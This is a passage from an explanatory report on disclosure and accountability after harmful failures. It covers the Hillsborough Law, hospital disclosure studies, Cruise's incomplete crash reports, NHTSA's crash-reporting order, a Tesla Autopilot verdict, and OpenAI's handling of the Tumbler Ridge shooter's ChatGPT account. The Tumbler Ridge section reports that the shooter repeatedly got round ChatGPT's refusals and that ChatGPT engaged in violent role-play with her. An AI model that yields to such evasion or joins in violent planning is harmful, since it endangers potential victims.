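The Bill stalled in the House of Commons over how the duty should apply to spies. In the committee debate in TheyWorkForYou's *Schedule 1* (2025), one member quoted the barrister Pete Weatherby on the inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, which killed 22 people. Weatherby said that MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, had given the inquiry "a false narrative" and that the judge who chaired it had found MI5's account incorrect. Lord Evans, a former head of MI5, said in Hansard's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Second sitting) Debate* (2025) that the agency was trying to reconcile openness with the other constraints on its work, not avoiding accountability.

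Bereaved families pressed the government to apply the law to the intelligence agencies, and it agreed, with a "secure process" for sensitive material (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). Under this compromise, an intelligence officer gives secret information to the head of the agency, who must pass it to the inquiry. The head can ask for restrictions on disclosure but must show the inquiry enough to decide the request. The head can also ask a minister to replace the inquiry with a statutory one. This is a real concession, because an agency cannot decide on its own to withhold relevant facts. But each officer still has to report through the head, and in the Manchester case the agency's official account was false.

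The Commons approved the Bill unanimously on 14 July 2026. Lawless expected the House of Lords to pass it within weeks, but UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* showed that it was still in the Lords on 26 November. One remaining dispute concerns MPs and peers, who would commit the offence of misleading the public only if they did so as ministers or in another official role. ExecProsec's *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law*, a petition against this exclusion, gives 7 December as the date of a vote. If the Lords change the Bill, the Commons must consider the changes before the Bill can become law.

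### Does openness lead to more lawsuits?

Hospitals and their insurers have long worried that telling patients about mistakes would invite claims. In *Public Office (Accountability) Bill moves through Parliament*, the British law firm Keoghs predicts that the Hillsborough Law would bring heavier disclosure obligations and possibly more litigation. Researchers in the United States have tested whether disclosure in hospitals leads to more claims, with mixed results.

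*Disclosure of Medical Injury to Patients* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2007) used a simulation to estimate what would happen if hospitals routinely disclosed serious injuries. It combined data on injuries and claims with experts' estimates of how patients would react. The model gave a 95% chance that the number of claims would rise and a 94% chance that the cost would rise.

The result follows from how few injured patients sue. Suppose negligence injures 100 patients and two of them sue. If disclosure dissuades one of those two but prompts ten of the other 98, the number of claims rises from two to eleven. Disclosure can dissuade most of the people who would have sued and still lead to more lawsuits, because many others learn from it that they have a case.

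At the University of Michigan's hospitals, however, claims and costs fell after a disclosure programme was introduced. In 2001 the hospitals began to investigate injuries themselves, tell patients what they found, and offer compensation when care had been unreasonable. If they judged the care reasonable, they explained why and defended any lawsuit. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, compared claims from 1995 to 2007, before and after the hospitals fully adopted the programme in 2003. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits and stays, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. Total liability costs fell by 59%, and the median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 to 0.95 years.

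The study had no comparison hospitals, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan towards the end of the study period, so some of the drop probably had other causes. One of the study's authors also ran the programme. The university employed its own doctors and insured itself, so it could decide quickly whether to pay. This could be much harder for a hospital that needs several insurers and independent doctors to agree. Even so, the results suggest that openness did not cause the surge in claims that the earlier model predicted.

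Four hospitals in Massachusetts later adopted a similar programme. *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism About Communication-And-Resolution Programs* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) followed 989 events there from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 91% did not meet the hospitals' criteria for compensation. The median payment in the others was $75,000, and only 5% of all the events led to a claim or lawsuit. These figures cannot show what would have happened without the programme. *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared trends at the four hospitals with trends at similar ones. Claims or defence costs improved at some of the four hospitals, and liability did not get worse at any of them.

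Apology laws have worked less well. Most US states have one, which typically stops patients from using a doctor's expression of sympathy as evidence in court. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, used eight years of records from a national insurer that covered 90% of US doctors in one specialty. They found that apology laws made doctors who did not regularly perform surgery more likely to be sued, and raised the average payment. The laws had no substantial effect for surgeons. One plausible reason is that patients usually know when an operation has gone wrong, but may learn of a missed diagnosis only from the apology.

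The researchers studied different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. The Michigan and Massachusetts programmes offered an investigation, an explanation and, where the hospital accepted fault, money. An apology law gives the patient none of these. It may encourage a doctor to say sorry but leave the patient to sue for the rest. The 2007 model estimated the effect of disclosure alone, and relied on experts' guesses about how patients would behave. The best-supported conclusion is that a hospital can be open without facing higher costs if it investigates promptly and compensates patients for its mistakes, but there is much less reason to expect this if it only apologises.

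A rise in claims would not necessarily mean that disclosure had failed. If patients injured by a hospital's negligence had gone uncompensated because they didn't know about it, some of the extra claims would be for money the hospital already owed them.

### From one patient to many deaths

All of these studies concern unrelated injuries to individual patients. A failure that kills dozens of people differs in ways that could increase or reduce the number of lawsuits. Families can share lawyers and experts, and evidence of a faulty update that one family obtains will help all the others. The hospitals, the company that built the assistant and the developer of the model may blame one another, so no single organisation can decide as quickly as Michigan could. But news coverage would alert many families anyway, so telling them directly might add few claims.

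Proving the cause of each death is harder still. Suppose the hospitals find 300 patients who died after the triage assistant ranked them too low, and statisticians estimate that 240 would have died anyway. On that estimate, the failure caused 60 of the 300 deaths, so the average chance that it caused any given death is 20%. In an ordinary negligence case in England, and in many US states, a family must show that the failure more likely than not caused the death. If nothing in the charts distinguishes the patients, all 300 families could lose. The EU's new product liability rules provide better access to evidence, but that would not remove the uncertainty.

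Michigan's practice of deciding each case on its merits would therefore lead to the wrong result here. An operator that wanted to compensate fairly could pay each family in proportion to the chance that the failure caused the death, or pay every family the same amount, as the Boeing fund does. Either way, it would have to contact all 300 families, including the 240 whose relatives would have died anyway, because it cannot tell which families those are.

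### The first conversation with a family

The English regulations are a sound basis for the first contact with a family, even where they do not apply. The hospital should usually make that contact, because it has the patient's records and may already know the relatives. The software company should give the hospital the technical facts quickly and make someone available to answer questions. Someone who has read the patient's chart should tell the family before the press finds out.

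The speaker should begin with the known facts about this patient and mention the software plainly. For example: "Your mother arrived at 9.40 in the evening. A computer program that helps us decide who is seen first gave her a lower priority than it should have, and she waited three hours for a doctor. We are very sorry." The speaker should then explain what the hospital doesn't know. It may not know why the program changed or whether earlier treatment would have saved her, and it may never be certain about the second. Saying so at the outset is better than implying that the investigation will settle everything. Nobody should guess at a cause or reassure the family that the delay made no difference.

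The family also needs a date for the next report and a named contact with a direct telephone number, preferably someone who will stay with the case until it ends. The hospital should report on that date even if it has learned nothing new, because relatives who hear nothing cannot tell whether the investigation is slow or the hospital is hiding its findings.

*Practical help* depends on what the family wants. It may include a copy of the medical records, counselling, an interpreter, money for travel or a funeral, and information on where to get independent legal advice. The hospital should not make any of this conditional on the family giving up a legal claim. It should also give the family the main points of the conversation in writing, because few people remember much of what they hear at such a time.

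## Automated vehicles: Cruise, Tesla and the US crash-reporting order

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on, dragging her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The car belonged to Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary that developed and operated its own vehicles. Cruise's managers knew about the dragging by the next morning, but its staff briefed public officials throughout that day without raising it.

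Nobody died in the Cruise crash, but few operators of AI systems have left such a full record of what their staff knew and whom they told. Most of that record comes from an inquiry by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors.

### From the collision to the first briefing

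At 9.29 p.m. a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against a red light, threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane, and fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over. It moved forward about 20 feet at around 7 miles an hour with the woman beneath it, and stopped when it detected interference with a wheel. Its programming allowed the car to travel up to 100 feet while looking for a safe place to stop.

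Within minutes Cruise had a 14-second clip that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but not the dragging. Early news stories blamed the Cruise car alone, partly because a fire department statement had not mentioned the Nissan. Senior staff, who felt "under siege", spent the night trying to correct this. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood showing how far the car had moved, but the law firm found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee understood that night what had happened. Fortune (2024) reports that the inquiry never established exactly what the company's remote assistance team had seen.

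At 3.45 a.m. an engineering director posted in a 77-person staff chat channel that the car had driven on for one or two car lengths after stopping. A colleague asked whether the woman was under it, and he replied that he believed so. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where the dragging was discussed, and at 6.28 staff received a 45-second video that showed it. At 6.45 the senior leaders, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, considered correcting the statement they had given the press overnight. They decided not to, and one employee described them as leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner".

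Cruise's first federal briefing was with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. In the preparatory meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", and to answer any questions.

### What each audience received on 3 October

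| Time | Audience | What Cruise gave them |
|---|---|---|
| 10.30 a.m. | NHTSA | A video that kept freezing; no mention of the dragging |
| 11.30 a.m. | California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A video, though the two sides dispute which one; no mention of the dragging |
| About 12.30 p.m. | California Public Utilities Commission | A telephone call that left out the dragging; Cruise says it offered the video, and the commission's analyst says it did not |
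| 1.40 p.m. | NHTSA | The full video, by upload |
| 2.37 p.m. | NHTSA | A written report that left out the dragging |
| 3.30 p.m. | City police, fire and transit officials | The full video, several times; staff confirmed the dragging when officials asked |
| Into the afternoon | Reporters | A clip that ended before the dragging, and a statement that the car had stopped immediately |

The engineering director presented from home over a poor internet connection. During the NHTSA meeting, he also paused the video at the impact to take questions and never restarted it. The DMV says the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise staff who attended the DMV meeting say they showed the full video, and a forensic check of the computer was inconclusive. The law firm thought the full video more likely, but called the dispute "beside the point" because nobody had told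 the DMV about the dragging. Two employees reported hearing that a colleague at the meeting was relieved that the DMV hadn't noticed it.

In the afternoon meeting with city officials, the video played properly. The officials saw the car move again and immediately asked about it, and Cruise's staff answered directly. The staff would confirm this, the worst fact, if asked but would not volunteer it, so what each agency learned depended on whether the internet connection was good enough to play the video properly.

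Cruise was more deliberate with reporters. Its communications team kept telling them that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact, hours after senior members of the team knew it had moved again. When *Forbes* asked about the dragging on 5 October, Cruise chose not to respond, and the magazine published the story the next day.

Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging for more ordinary reasons. A paralegal who did not know about it drafted the first report and sent it for approval to two company lawyers who did. The reviewers changed "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. Before filing the follow-up report on 11 October, the paralegal asked colleagues for updates. One replied that he had no news, meaning of the woman's condition, and the paralegal wrote that nothing had changed. The press had reported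 the dragging five days earlier. Cruise first described it in a written crash report to NHTSA on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

### Why Cruise's staff kept quiet

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement, weak coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a basic misunderstanding of Cruise's obligations to them. More than 200 people joined the online "war room" that night, but nobody was in charge of what Cruise disclosed. Several people who briefed officials had not seen the full video. Vogt and his chief operating officer closed the war room less than 24 hours after the crash.

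The firm did not find that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. It argued that Cruise was unlikely to have hidden the dragging from the DMV on the same day that it sent the video to NHTSA and showed it to the city. This is a reasonable argument against a plan to conceal, but it does not explain why nobody called the DMV back after the engineers presented their full analysis at midday.

The inquiry also had limits. The investigators had Cruise and GM as clients and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, observes that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's. Some contractors Cruise had laid off declined to talk or never replied. Messages written at the time support the timeline well, but the finding about intent relies more on what Cruise's staff remembered.

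### The suspension, the fines and the criminal charge

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 because the car's behaviour was unsafe and the company's omission had hindered the department's oversight. The DMV had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 driving systems. Vogt resigned in November, and the company cut 24% of its staff in December. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding the business.

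The fines were small by comparison. Cruise settled with the utilities commission for $112,500 in 2024. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed that September, it paid $1.5 million for the two incomplete crash reports. In November it accepted a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It paid another $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, the same kind of deal Boeing made in 2021. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for publishing the inquiry's findings, sharing some legally privileged documents and parting with the employees responsible.

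That charge is in tension with the law firm's conclusion ten months earlier that the evidence did not show an intent to mislead. The firm mainly judged the briefings, while the charge concerned the written report, and an intent to "influence" an investigation is broader than a plan to deceive. Still, Cruise's own inquiry should not settle what its staff intended.

The prosecutors relied on an omission in the report, not a false sentence. NHTSA's form required a description of the "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", and leaving out the dragging made the report inaccurate. NHTSA had received the full video about an hour earlier, but this did not excuse the omission. When the law requires a complete account, a report that omits the worst fact can count as false even if everything in it is accurate. Cruise's statement to reporters that the car had stopped immediately was arguably more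 misleading, but nobody fined the company for it because no rule required it to give reporters a full account.

The developer of the hypothetical triage assistant could make the same mistake. It might report that an update had changed some priority scores and that it had since restored the earlier version. This would be true, but the regulator would not learn that patients had died. One simple safeguard is to compare the draft report with the team's preparatory notes. Cruise had identified the biggest issue in its notes but left it out of the report it filed five hours later.

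### How the Standing General Order works

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving under its Standing General Order. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies only to manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names, so car owners do not have to report anything. There were 106 named companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

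The order covers two kinds of technology. An *automated driving system* does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a robotaxi. *Level 2 driver assistance*, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls the speed while a human supervises. The order covers a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. This includes crashes where the driver took over, or the system switched off, just before the impact.

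A company has five calendar days to report a crash that kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if any vehicle needs towing after the crash. The company must report less serious crashes involving these systems monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash, even if that notice is an unverified complaint or a news story. Investigating whether the allegation is true does not extend the deadline. The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

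Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to file an update on the tenth day, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Now they have to update a report only if they learn something materially new, and the update is due by the 15th of the following month. The amendment also ended monthly reports from companies with nothing to report, and most duplicate reports by different companies about the same crash.

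Cruise had known about the dragging for almost eleven hours when it filed its first report, which omitted it, and the second report omitted it too, so the case does not show that one day was too short. A longer deadline may help a company that is still retrieving data from a wrecked car, but it also means NHTSA could learn up to four days later about a fault that other cars on the road may share. Requiring a brief notice within a day and a fuller report on the fifth day would have avoided that delay.

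NHTSA publishes the reports every month, with personal information removed. Companies may claim confidentiality for only three items: the software version, whether the car was operating within the conditions its system was designed for, and the written narrative. The narrative is the most important of these, because it is where Cruise left out the dragging. For years, Tesla claimed confidentiality for nearly all of its narratives. When a company does this, outsiders can see that a crash happened but cannot check whether its account is complete.

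### What the crash data can and cannot show

The reports work best as an early warning. NHTSA says reports of crashes involving driver assistance have informed many investigations. A report shows only that the automation was on at the time of the crash or shortly before, not that it caused the crash.

NHTSA's published data also cannot show which company's cars are safer, because the order does not collect mileage. A company with 100 crashes in 50 million miles would report five times as many crashes as one with 20 in 2 million, but its crash rate would be only a fifth as high (two per million miles rather than ten).

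NHTSA expects about 2,800 five-day reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,700 on driver assistance, although cars with driver assistance outnumber driverless ones many times over. The higher number of reports per driverless car doesn't show that these cars are far more dangerous, because they work long hours in crowded cities. Their operators also usually have detailed sensor records of any collision, while a manufacturer may never hear about a crash in a privately owned car. A company can therefore look worse than others because it monitors its cars better.

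When several organisations asked for changes to the order in 2026, NHTSA declined to add mileage to the reporting requirements. It said that the order was not meant for "apples-to-apples" comparisons and that the agency could ask for mileage in an investigation. But its settlement with Cruise required the company to report every 90 days how many miles it had driven in each postal district, so robotaxi operators can evidently supply the figure. Manufacturers whose customers own the cars would find this harder, so NHTSA could start with the robotaxi fleets.

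Consumer Reports (2025) welcomed the decision to keep the programme but said the amendment did little about underreporting. NHTSA says it checks police reports, news stories and complaints for missing crashes. It refused to require independent verification, arguing that this would delay the first report. Checking a sample of reports afterwards would avoid that delay and better test whether companies are leaving things out.

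### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, two years before the order existed, a Tesla Model S ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, was standing beside it with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The crash killed her and seriously injured him. The driver, George McGee, had Autopilot on and had looked down for a phone he had dropped. Benavides' family and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defective and that the company had given drivers too much confidence in it. McGee settled with them separately.

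A central dispute was over the car's own record of the crash. According to the plaintiffs' evidence, the car sent video and sensor data to Tesla's servers within minutes and then marked its local copy for deletion. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it did not have this data. A specialist they hired recovered it from the car's Autopilot computer, and Tesla then found that its servers had held a copy all along. The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the car had detected the obstacle ahead but had not warned the driver.

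Tesla denied hiding anything. Its lawyers said the company had honestly believed the data did not exist, but admitted it had handled the matter clumsily. Tesla also said the data supported its case. McGee was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and he had accepted responsibility from the start. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault and that no car made in 2019 or since would have prevented the crash.

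In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict concerned the car's design and Tesla's warnings, and did not decide whether the company had concealed the data. Even if Tesla's account is true, the family had to rely on the company to search its own servers properly, and got the evidence only because they could pay someone to extract it from the wreck. The Standing General Order would not have solved this problem, because it requires companies to report to NHTSA but gives families no right to the underlying data.

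Tesla said it would appeal, citing errors of law and irregularities at the trial. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla's next step was to appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

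## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and OpenAI's disclosures

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. At the local secondary school she then killed five students and an education assistant before killing herself. Another 27 people survived with injuries. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her from its chatbot, ChatGPT, over violent content but had not told the police.

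A person carried out these killings, so the AI system's contribution is harder to determine than after a car crash. The families allege that staff at OpenAI, which built and runs ChatGPT, saw a danger and did not warn the police. They also allege that ChatGPT's replies encouraged the shooter or helped her plan. As in the Tesla case, the company held much of the evidence.

### What OpenAI knew in June 2025

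OpenAI described how it had handled the account in a letter of 26 February from its vice-president of global policy to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system detected the account and that staff then reviewed it for breaches of the company's rules and for possible referral to the police. They banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for a referral.

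The Wall Street Journal reported in February that some of the reviewers had disagreed, which O'Leary did not mention. About a dozen employees saw the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence, and some wanted to contact Canadian police. Managers decided that the conversations did not meet the threshold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). British Columbia alleges the same in its lawsuit against the company. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* describes a complaint alleging that OpenAI rejected two separate recommendations to refer the account.

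The chat logs became public on 8 December. *Mass Murderer's Chilling ChatGPT Logs Revealed* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Van Rootselaar discussed mass murder with ChatGPT for well over a year and expressed a wish to commit a mass shooting as early as December 2024. ChatGPT often refused her requests at first, but she repeatedly got round the refusals. OpenAI points out that ChatGPT encouraged her to seek outside help more than 500 times. This is evidence that some safeguards worked, but it also means that she kept showing signs of distress as the conversations continued.

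The June decision has to be judged on what she had written by then, and a message in the logs does not prove that a reviewer read it. The attack came eight months after the review, so it may not have been imminent in June. OpenAI may therefore have applied its test correctly, in which case the test itself was at fault. Requiring imminence makes sense when police must respond immediately. But police also have slower options, such as checking whether someone has access to guns or arranging a mental health visit, which are most useful while an attack is still months away.

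The ban left OpenAI knowing less about Van Rootselaar, because she opened a second account that the company's system for catching returning banned users did not detect. OpenAI discovered that account only after the police had released her name.

| Claim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI reviewed and banned the first account in June 2025 and did not tell the police | Admitted |
| OpenAI missed the second account until after the shooting | Admitted |
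| ChatGPT took part in violent role-play with the shooter | Shown in the published logs |
| Staff urged a referral and managers overruled them | Alleged in lawsuits and reported in the press |
| ChatGPT helped her plan the attack | Alleged |
| A call to the police could have prevented the shooting | Alleged |
| OpenAI was negligent | Alleged, not proved |

### What OpenAI disclosed after the shooting

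OpenAI told Canadian police about the banned account, and about the second account after finding it. O'Leary did not give a date for either contact. The public learned of the ban from the Wall Street Journal.

Solomon summoned OpenAI's senior staff to Ottawa on 24 February. Ministers left the meeting disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes", and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. In her letter two days later, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing in a conversation. She wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now helped assess difficult cases, and that OpenAI would have referred the June account to the police under the new criteria.

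She also promised that OpenAI would set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police, send distressed users to local support services, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use to flag violence. It would also keep working with the Canadian government on the referral criteria.

The letter was fairly candid for a company writing 16 days after a mass shooting. O'Leary volunteered the second account, which reflected badly on OpenAI, and conceded that the company would have decided differently under its current rules. She wrote that OpenAI had brought in the experts "several months ago", before the shooting, but did not say when the new criteria took effect. If OpenAI was already using them before 10 February, it could have rechecked the accounts it had banned under the old criteria, and might have found Van Rootselaar's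 in time.

Solomon raised this point in a video call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 4 March. Solomon said Altman agreed that the company would review previously flagged cases under the new criteria and report any that met them to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force investigating the shooting. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the call but not that promise, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Solomon also said that OpenAI would report on its new systems for identifying high-risk users, and that he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government research body, to examine the report. OpenAI could show whether it had kept the promise to review old cases, without exposing any user, by publishing how many it reviewed and how many it referred to the RCMP.

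In a letter to the town dated 23 April, Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the banned account. He named the decision he regretted, which many corporate apologies avoid, but did not mention the employees who reportedly wanted to call the police or make any specific commitments. He had earlier promised the apology to British Columbia's premier, David Eby, who announced the promise before the letter appeared. Eby accepted that an apology was needed but found this one "grossly insufficient" given what the families had suffered, according to The Next Web.

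Evidence from US hospitals suggests that an apology without an explanation or compensation does little to prevent lawsuits. A 2006 British Columbia law stops plaintiffs from using an apology to prove fault. However, most of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have sued in a US federal court, and the federal rules of evidence have no general protection for apologies.

### The lawsuits

Cia Edmonds filed the first lawsuit in March, in British Columbia's Supreme Court. Her daughter Maya Gebala, then 12, was shot three times and survived with a severe brain injury. Edmonds alleges that ChatGPT gave the shooter information and guidance for planning a mass killing. Other families and survivors sued in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

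Witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more lawsuits at the start of September. Eby blamed the lawsuits on OpenAI, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). He was not neutral, since his government had announced in July that it would also sue the company. But if he is right, OpenAI gave up a chance to offer families an explanation and money together.

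Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss in mid-September. The company argued that courts in British Columbia should hear the cases. A US court can dismiss a lawsuit on this ground if another country's courts are available and clearly more convenient. OpenAI said the shooting involved British Columbia's police, schools, gun regulation and mental health care, and that many witnesses and records were in the province.

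British Columbia filed its own lawsuit in San Francisco on 21 September. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the province chose California because that is where OpenAI decided not to report the account. The province alleges that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

Both sides are partly right about where the evidence is. A judge in British Columbia could more easily obtain police and medical records, while one in California could more easily question the people who made the decision in June 2025. The choice of court also affects how much money could be awarded, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering.

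### Why the judge unsealed the chat logs

For months Eby chose not to ask what was in the logs because he feared compromising the RCMP's investigation. The province later asked OpenAI for them, and the company refused. "We should all be asking them why," Sharma said in September. The ongoing police investigation and the privacy of other people the shooter might have mentioned were among the respectable reasons for caution. But OpenAI was also a defendant, and the logs were the main evidence of how its product had behaved.

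The American magazine *Mother Jones* published extracts from the conversations in September and November. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Altman asked the federal court in California to keep the logs sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused most of that request on 3 December (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

US courts presume that the public may read their records, so anyone who wants to seal a document like this must give specific, compelling reasons that outweigh the public's interest in seeing it. OpenAI asked for a "blanket" seal, which Corley found especially inappropriate because the press had already published many of the conversations. A party that wants everything sealed must justify secrecy for the harmless and well-known passages as well as the sensitive ones.

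OpenAI's other arguments relied on interests that belonged mostly to other people:

- **The police investigation.** Publishing evidence can influence witnesses or alert suspects. But the RCMP had not asked the court to seal anything, and OpenAI could not simply assume a harm that the investigators themselves had not claimed.
- **British Columbia's privacy law.** Corley called OpenAI's reference to it "vague". The sealing motions had been pending for more than a month, and nobody in the province had come forward to claim a privacy interest. The provincial government opposed the seal.
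- **The Stored Communications Act.** This US law of 1986 limits when email and similar services may disclose their users' messages. Corley held that OpenAI had not shown that it applied to ChatGPT. That leaves room for another company to make the argument better, so the order is weak authority for the idea that chatbot conversations have no protection under the Act.

The plaintiffs had also asked for some redactions. Corley refused to redact potential sexual content involving a minor, because the case depends partly on how ChatGPT responded to a user who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. She accepted the request to redact tactical advice and guidance on making explosives or other weapons. The parties had 14 days to meet about a "narrowly tailored proposal" for filing those passages under seal.

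Unlike the rest, the weapons passages are dangerous to publish because a stranger could follow the instructions. Most readers can judge OpenAI's conduct without them. Sealing them does prevent the public from checking how useful the advice was, which bears on how far ChatGPT contributed to the attack. The judge and the parties' experts can still read the passages, and the court could publish a description of the kind of help ChatGPT gave and whether it was accurate.

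This way of sorting the material would also work for other AI failures. If the 40 hospitals in the triage case faced lawsuits, the software company could ask a court to seal patients' names and diagnoses, but that wouldn't justify sealing the record of how the software had ranked the patients. The families in Tumbler Ridge waited almost ten months for the logs, and many of them must have first read parts of the conversations in a magazine. OpenAI could have offered them a private reading, with support, once the police had no objection.

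### Should AI companies have to warn the police?

People generally have no legal duty to stop someone else from committing a crime, except in some relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger to another person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. State lawmakers later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against victims who can reasonably be identified. A chatbot company has far more users than a therapist has patients, knows each of them less well and has not agreed to treat anyone, but it keeps a complete record of what they wrote.

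The gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University had also used ChatGPT. In a separate case over that shooting, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It would be harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known about Tumbler Ridge, because its staff had reviewed the shooter's account and considered a referral.

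The main practical objection to mandatory referral is the number of false alarms. Very few people who write about violence go on to commit it, so even an accurate filter will mostly flag harmless users. As an invented example, suppose that 10 million people in a country use a chatbot and five of them will carry out an attack in the next year. A strict threshold catches two of the five and wrongly flags about 100 harmless users. A looser threshold catches four and wrongly flags about 1,000.

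| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers referred | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Harmless users referred | 100 | 1,000 |
| Future attackers as a share of all referrals | about 2% | about 0.4% |

Under the looser threshold, police receive referrals for two more attackers and 900 more harmless people. If officers visited everyone on the list, they would find about one attacker per 250 visits and might soon stop taking the referrals seriously.

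The calculation changes if the police check their own records first. Suppose that three of the four attackers, but only 2% of the harmless users, have a history of police visits and guns at home. If the police put those people first, they have a list of 23, of whom three, or about one in eight, are future attackers. A small team could look into 23 cases properly. The fourth attacker would get only a records check, and the police would hold files on 980 harmless people they never visited.

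Something like this could have happened in Tumbler Ridge. Police had been to Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily taken the family's guns, as Harrison Dupré reports, but nobody could combine that history with the conversations OpenAI had. This is the best argument for a referral in this case, although the police had intervened before, and nobody can know what they would have done with one more warning or whether it would have prevented the shooting.

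The second objection is privacy. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that people would not want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and that he saw little difference with a chatbot. Amber Mac, a Canadian technology commentator, replied that chatbots differ from email because their makers design them to be agreeable and persuasive. That difference is a good reason to regulate how chatbots answer, but a weaker reason to send users' words to the police.

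A better reply to Geist is that the law can require companies to report threats they find without requiring them to search for threats. US law already treats child sexual abuse images this way for online services. A similar rule for threats would have covered the June account, which OpenAI's staff had already read. Reviewers would have to use much more judgement, however, because such images are illegal in themselves, while most violent writing is lawful. The rule would also give companies a reason not to look. Lawmakers could address that by requiring some monitoring, but this would bring back the surveillance that Geist objects to.

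The third objection is *chilled help-seeking*. People tell chatbots about violent or suicidal thoughts partly because they are afraid to tell anyone else. If they expect a police visit, some will stop, and the chatbot won't be able to direct them to help. A visit can also frighten a person in crisis and make things worse. The Tumbler Ridge case cannot show how many people would stop, and a government considering such a law should try to find out first. It could reduce the harm by sending less urgent cases to mental health workers.

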